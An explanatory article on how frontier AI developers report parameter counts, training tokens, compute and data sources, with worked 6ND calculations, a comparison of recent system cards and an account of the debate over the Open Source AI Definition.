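# What Frontier AI Developers Disclose and Withhold About Model Size and Training Data

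## Parameters, tokens and training compute

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Engineers describe its scale by how many parameters it has, how many tokens it processed in training, and how much arithmetic the training took. Developers used to publish the parameter and token counts routinely. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) listed both figures for each of the largest models of the day, including 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, and 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for DeepMind's Gopher. Most developers of the strongest models now publish neither figure, and outsiders have to estimate them from other evidence.

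A parameter, which engineers also call a weight, is one of the numbers that training adjusts. In a new network, these numbers are more or less arbitrary. The training program feeds the network text, compares each prediction with what followed, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After enough rounds, the model consists of the resulting numbers.

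A token is the unit of text that a model takes in and puts out, often a word or part of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reports 22.9 billion tokens from 16.2 billion words of web pages, or about 1.4 tokens per word. That ratio depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer tokens. The vocabulary in that paper had 50,257 entries, while the one that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model had about 128,000. The same number of tokens can therefore represent different amounts of text at different companies.

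Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model's behaviour and skills through example answers and practice on scored tasks. The token count a developer announces is nearly always the pretraining count.

A closed model is one whose weights are unpublished and which people can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds everything else. People disagree about whether open-weight models should also be called "open source".

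### Where the six comes from

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A short formula ties it to the other two figures:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters used to process each token, and D is the number of tokens processed. Hoffmann and colleagues credit the approximation to Kaplan and colleagues. It can be derived in a few lines.

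Nearly all the computation in a language model consists of multiplying the numbers that represent a token by the model's weights and adding up the products. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes 2N operations for N weights. To learn from the prediction, the training program runs a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each weight and with the inputs to each layer. The second result is used to repeat the process for the layer below. Because the backward pass makes two calculations for each one in the forward pass, *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, estimates that it takes about twice as much compute. Training therefore takes 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

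The formula omits some computation, mainly attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. By the approximations in Kaplan and colleagues and in *CWM*, the omitted compute is S/12d times the counted compute, where S is the length of the training sequences in tokens and d is the network's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For a network 8,000 wide, that is about 1% at the 1,024-token sequences Kaplan and colleagues used. At 64,000 tokens it would be roughly two thirds, which is one reason developers who train on long sequences have moved to sparse forms of attention that need less compute.

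6ND is also a theoretical count. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) adopts it because the number of operations a cluster actually performs varies with the implementation, while the formula puts every model on one scale. The discrepancies tend to be modest. For Gopher, the formula gives 5.0e23 FLOP (5.0 times ten to the power 23), while Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.76e23, which is 14% higher.

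### A worked example

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a good model to try it on because DeepSeek published both inputs. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes the arrangement: DeepSeek split large parts of the network into 256 "experts", and a small component called a router picks 8 of them for each token. The model thus has two sizes. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The idle experts do no arithmetic, so the active count goes into the formula:

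6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6.0e25 FLOP, 18 times too high. A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B provides a rough independent check on which count is right. Llama is a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, calculates Llama's training compute at 3.8e25 FLOP, between 11 and 12 times the DeepSeek-V3 figure. In *deepseek v3*, the software developer Simon Willison compared the chip time and found that Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours and DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million, a factor of 11. Hours on different chips are not equivalent, and some of the closeness between the two ratios may be luck. But if the total count were the right input, DeepSeek would have done about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as Meta in an eleventh of the chip time.

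### One budget, many models

If DeepSeek had published only its training compute of 3.3e24 FLOP, readers could divide by six to estimate the product of parameters and tokens (N × D ≈ 5.5e23), but they could not work out either number separately.

| Active parameters (N) | Tokens processed (D) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5 billion | 29.6 trillion | 1,600 |
| 37 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
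| 165 billion | 3.3 trillion | 20 |
| 740 billion | 0.74 trillion | 1 |

Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they take to run and in how well they perform. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving the smaller models more tokens and the larger ones fewer to keep total compute the same. At every budget, error was lowest at an intermediate size. They then used the same compute budget as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the compute figure alone would not distinguish the two models. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it across a large range of tests.

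The same work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, but the rule is unreliable for picking a point on the curve. Before 2022, developers trained on too little text for it to hold; Gopher's ratio was about 1. Developers now train on much more text than the rule implies. Applied to DeepSeek-V3, it puts the active parameters at 165 billion, four and a half times too high, and the tokens too low by the same factor. DeepSeek's later V4-Flash had some 2,500 tokens per active parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 to 1 is the best ratio only for getting the lowest training error from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects to serve a model to millions of people also pays for every answer, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve.

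Compute is even less informative about total parameters, which do not appear in the formula. A model with 37 billion active parameters might have 37 billion in total or a trillion.

### Which parameters, which tokens

When GPT-3 was released, a model's parameter count determined how much memory it needed and how much arithmetic it did per token. Together with the number of training tokens, it also determined the training compute. In mixture-of-experts models, memory still depends on the total parameter count, but the arithmetic per token depends on the number of active parameters. The ratio of total to active parameters has been growing. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, released in late 2023, had 46.7 billion parameters with 13 billion active, a ratio of under 4. For DeepSeek-V3 the ratio is 18. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active for V4-Pro, a ratio of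 33.

Sometimes even two numbers are too few. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory called Engram. It uses 8 billion parameters per token while it processes a prompt and 16 billion while it generates the answer. DeepSeek claims that the pretrained model has comparable abilities to V4-Pro's with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. The third is correct if one leaves Engram out; with Engram it is nearly half. The quarter matches neither 8 billion (a sixth of V4-Pro's 49 billion) nor 16 billion (a third), though it does match their average. None of this is improper, and DeepSeek states all the components openly. But a reader who met only one of these figures would not know which model it described. The choice matters for compute too: 6ND gives 4.3e24 FLOP with 16 billion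 active parameters and half that with 8 billion. (The higher figure is probably closer, since in training the model has to make a prediction at every token.)

Parameter counts are also ambiguous in smaller ways. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, from N. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues included them, and that excluding them can bias estimates for small models. Willison lists DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's report lists 671 billion, presumably because the two counts cover different parts of the model.

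Token counts are harder to interpret because they can refer to tokens processed or to unique tokens. The D in the formula is tokens processed, including repeats, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the organisation fills in its database, multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of passes over it. Kaplan and colleagues typically trained for 250,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or 131 billion tokens processed. Their training set held about 22 billion tokens, so the model went over the same text roughly six times, and either figure would accurately describe the run. Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than they used, so their counts involve no second pass over the corpus.

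The distinction doesn't matter for calculating compute if the processed figure is known. But that figure can be badly misleading about how much distinct material went into a model, or how likely it is that a given book or test question was included. DeepSeek describes V3's 14.8 trillion tokens as "diverse and high-quality", and Willison says they are "not otherwise documented". The 45 trillion tokens used to train V4.1-Flash include images as well as text, so a comparison with V3's count is even less exact.

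Other models also generate some training text, usually called synthetic data. DeepSeek, for example, used data generated by its reasoning model R1 in post-training V3. Synthetic text counts toward D when a model trains on it, but the operations used to generate it do not. DeepSeek took this practice further with V4, first training separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, and then training a single model to imitate them. The 33 trillion tokens it reports for V4-Pro are pretraining tokens and exclude both of these steps.

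The 6ND estimate fits reinforcement learning worst. In this form of post-training, the model produces attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute into generating the attempts, updating the model and evaluating the reward. Only the updating resembles ordinary training. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, because it needs no backward pass. Scoring takes almost no compute if it only checks a sum, but much more if it runs a second large model. One can convert all this compute into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens, as *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does to compare the stages on one compute budget, but the conversion requires details of the run that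 a headline token count does not include.

For DeepSeek-V3 the omission hardly mattered, since post-training took only about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours. Post-training's share may no longer be so small. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that fixed a total compute budget and looked for the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, so these percentages may not apply to them. The upward trend is consistent with DeepSeek's account of training V4.1-Flash, for which it progressively scaled up the data, tasks and attempts in reinforcement learning. The introduction to DeepSeek's report gives the number of pretraining tokens, 45 trillion, but no figure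 for reinforcement learning. Wilhelm recommends that papers on reinforcement learning publish the total compute and how it divides among model size, generation, updating and feedback.

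## What developers' own documents report

### 2020 to 2023

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported the model's 175 billion parameters, its 300 billion training tokens, its training compute of about 3.1e23 FLOP, and the make-up of its training text. About 60% of the text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) In a well-known omission, the paper did not explain what was in the book collections, which it called Books1 and Books2.

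Other laboratories were about as open. In the spring of 2022 DeepMind published the size and token count of Chinchilla, and Google did the same for PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Google also listed the sources of PaLM's training text: 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books, and the rest code, Wikipedia and news. Putting PaLM's parameter and token counts into the 6ND formula gives 2.5e24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute.

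Developers began to withhold more in March 2023, when OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI described the model as a Transformer (the standard network design for language models) pretrained on public and licensed data, but declined, for reasons of competition and safety, to disclose anything further about its size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. In May 2023 Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, though it had published nearly everything about PaLM in April 2022. Some developers kept publishing parameter and token counts. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and DeepSeek still publishes both figures. Both companies also released the weights of those models, so anyone could have counted the parameters without the published figures.

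### What the current cards contain

Developers now usually publish a system card, which some call a model card, with each major model. It describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. It also tends to have a short passage on training near the front, where a reader would look for the model's size and training data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's current flagship, has a "Model Data and Training" section with one sentence about data. According to that sentence, OpenAI trained Astra, like its other models, on "diverse datasets", which it filtered, partly to reduce personal information. The rest of the section explains that reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer, and notes that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. The section gives no parameter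 count, token count, architecture, cutoff date or compute figure.

In the safety overview at the front of the same card, OpenAI lists changes to the composition of Astra's pretraining data among the sources of the model's improved alignment (how well its behaviour follows what its developer intended). By OpenAI's own account, the mix of training text matters for safety, but neither the overview nor the data section describes the mix or how it changed.

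Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages, with less than a page on training data and process. Most of that page concerns Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic says its web crawler, ClaudeBot, follows robots.txt (a file where site owners list what automated visitors may read) and stays out of password-protected pages. It gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. It also says that Fable and Mythos have identical weights and differ in their safeguards, so they are the same size. The section does not give that size, the number of tokens or the architecture.

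Anthropic (2026) also maintains a Transparency Hub, a web page with a summary table for each Claude model. Each table has a row labelled "Model architecture and training methodology". For Claude Opus 5.5, the company's leading model, this row has one sentence on pretraining with "large, diverse datasets" and one on post-training, but does not describe the architecture. The rows for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic calls a small model, repeat those sentences with the name changed. The rows do not indicate how much larger Opus is than Haiku.

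Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists 28 cards for Gemini models alone. Some are brief updates that refer to an earlier card for the substance. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture, training data and data processing, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers to Gemini 3.6 Flash for architecture. This is reasonable for a small revision, but it leaves a reader unsure what changed. Google DeepMind wrote at the top of the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more information than in earlier cards, and that it hoped fuller detail about the training dataset would help developers.

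xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of training stages among these closed models. xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, describes pretraining, then a stage of "supplemental training" that lasted longer than the one for Grok 4.5, then post-training. The supplemental stage used engineering texts, model-generated text on reasoning and advanced technical subjects, and anonymised records of work in the code editor Cursor. xAI also had Grok 4.5 produce worked examples for post-training and used model-based checks to remove faulty ones. The card places Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale model family", where the number appears to indicate size.

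The table compares these documents with DeepSeek's reports on two open-weight models. "Not stated" means the figure does not appear in the passages that describe the model and its training.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
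| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, despite a row with that label |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Refers to Gemini 3 Pro |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | "1.5T-scale", unit not given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | Mixture-of-experts |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 8 billion for the prompt, 16 billion for the answer | 45 trillion, images included | Mixture-of-experts with a lookup memory |

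None of the closed models' entries gives training compute either. A reader can calculate V4-Pro's pretraining compute as 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7e24 FLOP, but the closed models' entries give neither the parameter count nor the token count that this formula requires.

Google leaves Gemini's size out of the model card's description but publishes parameter counts for Gemma 4, its family of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and count. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists 25.2 billion total parameters for the mixture-of-experts version, of which fewer than 4 billion are active.

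### The training-data paragraphs side by side

The closed developers describe their data in different terms. OpenAI's card describes it in a single sentence. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. xAI lists public data, data it generated internally, and data to which it "has secured the necessary rights". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the pretraining data as "a large-scale, diverse collection" across many domains and modalities (kinds of input, such as text, images and sound).

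Anthropic and xAI mostly sort their data by how they obtained it. A "private dataset" might hold medical records, chess games or court filings, so the label indicates something about access and perhaps copyright, but very little about what the model could have learned. Google comes closer to describing content, since it mentions domains and modalities. None of these passages gives proportions, so a developer could double the share of computer code between two versions of a model without having to change its description. The earlier GPT-3 paper gave a crude breakdown, in which Wikipedia made up 3% of the training text and filtered web pages 60%.

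OpenAI's sentence is the least informative because it explicitly covers all of the company's models, so it would be equally accurate for an OpenAI model a tenth of Astra's size.

Small differences in wording are hard to interpret. The paragraph on Fable 5.1 does not mention user data, while the Transparency Hub's entry for Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, lists "user data" without qualification. Anthropic writes that the mix for Sonnet 5.5 "may" contain what users sent in as feedback or bug reports, along with anything else they agreed to let the company train on. The list of sources for Haiku 5.5 includes the same kinds of user data without the "may". The four descriptions may reflect real differences in training, or several people may have drafted them under the same data policy. The second explanation seems more likely for models that one company released within about six weeks, but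 the documents don't show which is correct, and the answer matters to people who want to know whether their conversations went into a particular model.

General wording like this can also appear in place of an answer to a specific question. Stanford CRFM, a research centre, scores Google's disclosures in its *Google Transparency Report*, which includes a question about the five largest sources of usage data from Google's own products. The passage recorded under that question opens with the same words about a large-scale pretraining dataset as the Deep Think card, and the scorers gave it zero.

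Open-weight developers do not necessarily disclose more about the content of their training data. DeepSeek published V3's parameter count, token count and GPU hours, but described the text as "diverse and high-quality", which is close to OpenAI's phrase.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that European Union law requires, discloses more about Astra's data than the system card does. It names Common Crawl as a source and GPTBot as OpenAI's crawler. It also lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of some of the synthetic data, and confirms that OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings. OpenAI completed the summary the day before it published the card, so it chose to keep the card's sentence about training data brief.

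### Cutoff dates

Closed developers tend to publish a cutoff date because customers need to know how recent a model's knowledge is, but the term "cutoff date" has more than one meaning.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a page in OpenAI's documentation for software developers, lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the model. In the form for the EU, OpenAI wrote that it had crawled the web from approximately March 2013 to May 2026 and had collected some of the data "no later than 6 August 2026". That last date is more than three months after the advertised cutoff and four weeks before the model's release.

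These dates can be consistent with each other. A knowledge cutoff is roughly the latest date for which a developer expects the model to know about world events. Post-training can use later material without changing that date. For example, a worked solution to an algebra problem from July 2026 teaches the model nothing about that month's news. xAI gives separate dates for Grok 4.6. Its pretraining data stops in January 2026, and its supplemental stage used data generated as late as June. Anthropic reports a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Fable 5.1 but gives no separate date for post-training data.

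The distinction matters to anyone who uses a cutoff to decide whether a test is fair. Suppose a researcher publishes exam questions in June 2026 and gives them to Astra. The model could have trained on them even though they are newer than its knowledge cutoff of 30 April, because OpenAI was still collecting some data in the summer. Most of those later datasets probably have nothing to do with the exam, but the advertised cutoff can't rule out that some do. With Grok 4.6, a researcher who knew only the pretraining date would treat everything after January as unseen, and would be wrong about up to five months of material.

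### Partial figures

Some statements only partly disclose a model's size or training data. They can be useful, but they usually cover something narrower than what a reader wants to know.

Google has described its Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts models without giving a size. Such models have fewer active parameters than total parameters, but the description doesn't give the ratio. If someone inferred from a model's serving speed that it had 50 billion active parameters, the total would be about 180 billion at Mixtral's ratio of total to active parameters and about 1.6 trillion at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's ratio is even higher.

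xAI's "1.5T-scale" is more specific, but the card does not define it. Could it mean tokens? Almost certainly not. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. In its xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*, it explained that it developed Grok 4.6 from the Grok 4.5 checkpoint, a saved copy of that model's weights. So the text behind Grok 4.6 amounts to several times 1.5 trillion tokens at the very least. The natural reading is 1.5 trillion total parameters, rounded. "Scale" leaves some room, and a figure for a family need not be exact for each member, though further training from a checkpoint normally leaves the number of parameters alone.

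Even on that reading, the training compute is very uncertain. Assuming xAI used at least 10 trillion training tokens, if Grok 4.6 were a dense model, all 1.5 trillion parameters would count in the formula, and training would have taken at least 9e25 FLOP. If it had the same ratio of total to active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 45 billion would be active, and the minimum would fall to 2.7e24 FLOP. The second design is much more plausible, judging by how other developers now build models of this size, but the card does not state which design xAI used.

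The partial figure for Astra concerns hardware. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Calculating the training compute would also require knowing how long the GPUs ran, which chips they were, and how efficiently OpenAI used them. DeepSeek-V3's entire training took 2.788 million GPU hours, which 100,000 GPUs would complete in 28 hours. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million, or just under 13 days on the same cluster, and a 90-day run would total 216 million. OpenAI's statement is consistent with all three totals. It does show that OpenAI had a very large cluster available, which makes a small training run unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

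Anthropic's partial disclosures are relative. It describes Haiku 5.5 as "small" and says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same network. These statements may be enough for a customer choosing between Anthropic's products, but they do not allow a comparison with any other company's model.

### What an outsider can check

If a model's weights are public, outsiders can check the developer's parameter count by downloading the files and counting the values in them. Such checks reveal small discrepancies, such as the two totals in circulation for DeepSeek-V3, and would soon expose a false figure. Only the company and its partners have a closed model's files, so outsiders would have to take the developer's word for a published size unless they found indirect evidence against it.

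In both cases, readers have to rely on the developer for the token count. The weights don't record how much text the model was trained on, and training runs of very different lengths can produce files of exactly the same size.

Readers can still check whether a developer's figures are consistent with each other. For DeepSeek-V3, dividing 3.3e24 FLOP by 2.788 million GPU hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which has a theoretical peak of about 2,000 trillion per second at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work, and about half that at 16-bit. Training runs always fall well short of the peak, so 330 trillion is believable. If DeepSeek had claimed to train on 100 trillion tokens in the same number of GPU hours, each chip would have needed about 2,200 trillion operations per second, which is more than the hardware can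 do.

This check would catch a gross exaggeration of the token count but not an understatement, because training on fewer tokens in the same number of GPU hours would merely look inefficient. The GPU hours also come from the same report as the token count, so the check would not detect a company adjusting both figures together. There is no particular reason to think DeepSeek did this, since the reported numbers fit together well and other developers have an interest in finding out if they can't be reproduced. Still, agreement between two of a company's own figures is weaker evidence than an outside measurement.

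The cards' change logs suggest that errors surface when outsiders can check the results. xAI corrected its results on four evaluations within five days of publishing the Grok 4.6 card. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. Outsiders can rerun many such tests on the released model, which gives developers a practical reason to get them right. Developers face no equivalent pressure to get a token count right, so an addition error or a total copied from an earlier version of the plan could stay in the document permanently.

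Third-party scoring does not fill this gap, since it usually measures whether a company has disclosed something. Stanford CRFM gave Google a point for disclosing the name of its crawler control and how websites can opt out. That disclosure deserves credit, but crediting it is different from examining what the crawler collected.

Accurate figures can also differ because developers count different things. Google's Gemma 4 documentation gives some models an "effective" parameter count well below the total, because large tables in those models are used only for quick lookups. DeepSeek gives the lookup memory in V4.1-Flash its own figure, separate from the main network's. Both conventions are legitimate, but a ranking that mixed effective counts with totals would put models in the wrong order. Product names can also be slightly imprecise. The Gemma model that Google calls "26B" has 25.2 billion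 parameters.

The mismatch can be larger for tokens. In the EU form, OpenAI placed Astra's text in the band above 10 trillion tokens. Developers use this form to report the estimated size of their training data, and they may leave out datasets that keep changing. DeepSeek's figure of 45 trillion for V4.1-Flash is the number of tokens used in pretraining, including images. If OpenAI trained on part of its text several times, the number of tokens processed could far exceed the size of the dataset. Even an exact figure in OpenAI's form would therefore not show which model processed more tokens in training.

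## Open weight and open source

### Counting Llama 3's parameters

A downloaded model consists mainly of the weights, which take up many gigabytes, and a short configuration file with the dimensions that software needs to load them. The parameter count can be calculated from those dimensions, and the calculation for Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, is simple enough to do by hand. Users have posted copies of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A second copy there, from the version tuned for conversation, has the same dimensions.

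The network represents each token by 4,096 numbers and passes them through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Attention uses four matrices (grids of weights). Two of them measure 4,096 by 4,096. The other two produce the "keys" and "values" that later tokens look up, and measure only 4,096 by 1,024 because Llama 3 shares 8 sets of keys and values among 32 attention heads. The feed-forward step uses three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336. Outside the layers, the network has an embedding table, with 4,096 numbers for each of the 128,256 vocabulary entries, and an output matrix of the same size that scores every possible next token.

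| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 41,943,040 |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176,160,768 |
| Scaling factors, one layer | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| One layer | Sum of the above | 218,112,000 |
| All layers | 32 × 218,112,000 | 6,979,584,000 |
| Embedding and output matrices | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 |
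| Final scaling factors | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Whole model | | 8,030,261,248 |

The count takes some care. The configuration file names the program that runs the model but does not list the matrices, so the number in each layer has to be found in that program's public code. Someone who overlooked the shared keys and values would get 8.84 billion, while assuming that the embedding table doubled as the output matrix, as it does in some models, would give 7.50 billion.

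The size of the weight files provides a second check on the parameter count. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3-8B Files* lists four weight files of 4.6, 4.7, 4.6 and 1.1 gigabytes, or 15.0 in total. The configuration specifies a number format that uses two bytes per parameter, so 8.03 billion parameters should take up 16.06 billion bytes. That is 14.96 gigabytes if the listing counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes, as many file listings do.

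The configuration file doesn't list the number of training tokens or describe the data. In the model card, Meta reports "15T+" tokens from "a new mix of publicly available online data" and says the data includes nothing from its users, but it doesn't name the sources.

Even the token count is less definite than it looks. Meta's model card gives "15T+" for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, although the smaller model's data stops in March 2023 and the larger one's in December 2023. The larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters but took only about five times as many GPU hours (6.4 million against 1.3 million). Meta's chips may have run less efficiently on the smaller model. If they were equally efficient, the smaller model would have processed about 1.8 times as many tokens as the larger one, which "15T+" would technically allow. Lower efficiency seems more likely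 to me, but the downloaded files are compatible with both explanations.

### The Open Source AI Definition

Llama 3 8B is an open-weight model. "Open source" is an older term from software. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a file that a computer can run but people can barely read. Open-source software comes with the source code and permission to use, change and redistribute it. What counts as source code is much less obvious for a language model, since nobody writes the weights.

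The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its answer in October 2024 as the Open Source AI Definition 1.0. Under this definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. They need suitable materials to do so, and the developer therefore has to release three things:

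- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes a complete description of all the data, its origin, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the public data and the data available from third parties, and state where to get each.
- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, with the settings used.
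- **Parameters:** the weights, on terms the initiative has approved.

The same requirements apply to a set of weights on its own. "Open Source weights" therefore means weights together with the training code and data information, which is far more than "open weights" means.

A developer who complied with the definition would reveal token counts, even though the definition does not mention them. The training settings would give the number of tokens processed, as they did for Kaplan and colleagues' models, and the data information should show how many of those tokens were repeats.

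It is less clear how much of the data itself the developer must hand over. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Anyone may copy and reshare open data. Public data can be inspected for as long as it stays online. Obtainable data is available from someone else, possibly for a fee. Unshareable data, such as medical records, has to stay private, and the developer has to provide only a detailed description of it. According to the same document, developers "must" share open data, but the definition itself requires only a list of publicly available data and where to obtain it. The OSPO Alliance's slides (2025) take the stricter view, calling for a complete list of the data plus "the actual dataset, when allowed".

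Before the definition was released, volunteers tested existing models against it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. The initiative has long approved Mixtral's licence, Apache 2.0, for software, so Mixtral must have failed because of missing components. The initiative stresses that these results are not certifications and that it won't review individual models, so in practice developers who call a model open source judge their own compliance.

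### Should the training data be required?

Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, reported that at least 20 organisations had endorsed the definition, including Suse, Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, but that discontent was growing. Much of it came from free-software advocates, who thought the definition let developers withhold too much of the training data.

Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected that the public could not reproduce a system from what the definition requires developers to release. He blamed the Open Source Initiative's decision during drafting that a definition was pointless if no existing system could meet it, which he said gave influence to companies that stood to gain from having their systems declared open source. He also thought it was too early for a definition, because the software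 definition came at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free programs, whereas in 2024 there were only a few language models to examine. Kühn wanted the initiative to reissue the text as recommendations.

He was less certain about what should replace it. Ideally, he wanted models trained only on public, freely licensed data, but he did not know whether that was the only way to respect users' rights. He expected finding a good answer to take at least a decade.

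The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' right to control their software, took a firmer position. Its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) announced the preliminary view that a machine-learning application is free only if users have the four freedoms over its training data and scripts as well as its software. The foundation's slides for the FOSDEM conference add that users should be able to retrain a system from scratch, not just train it further. In a statement quoted by FOSS Force (2025), the foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold medical records. It would still call the application nonfree, but says using it might be "ethically excusable" if it helped to diagnose disease.

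Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system, considered a similar rule. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records a proposal by Mo Zhou to keep models out of the main software archive if they came without their original training data or training program, whatever their licence. Zhou later withdrew it. Debian's view would have had some influence, because its guidelines were the main basis for the Open Source Initiative's original definition of open source software.

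The initiative replies that training data does not play the role in a model that source code plays in software. Programmers change software by editing its source code, but people who want to change a model usually train its existing weights further on new examples, without using the original data. The volunteers who worked on the definition concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than the data did.

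The initiative also argues that laws that let developers train on a text often don't let them redistribute it. Privacy rules restrict medical data, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. If open-source developers could use only data they were free to republish, they would be confined to what it calls a niche, while closed developers could train on everything else. Organisations that want stricter standards are free to set their own.

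Whether a description of the training data can replace the data itself depends on what someone wants to do with the model. A company can adapt a model to answer questions about its products without the pretraining data. A researcher who suspects that a benchmark's questions were in the training data has to search the data for them, which even a thorough description of sources and filters doesn't allow. Outsiders also can't directly check a description of data they can't see. So the initiative's argument is stronger than its critics' for modifying models but weaker for studying them, and the definition promises the freedom to do both.

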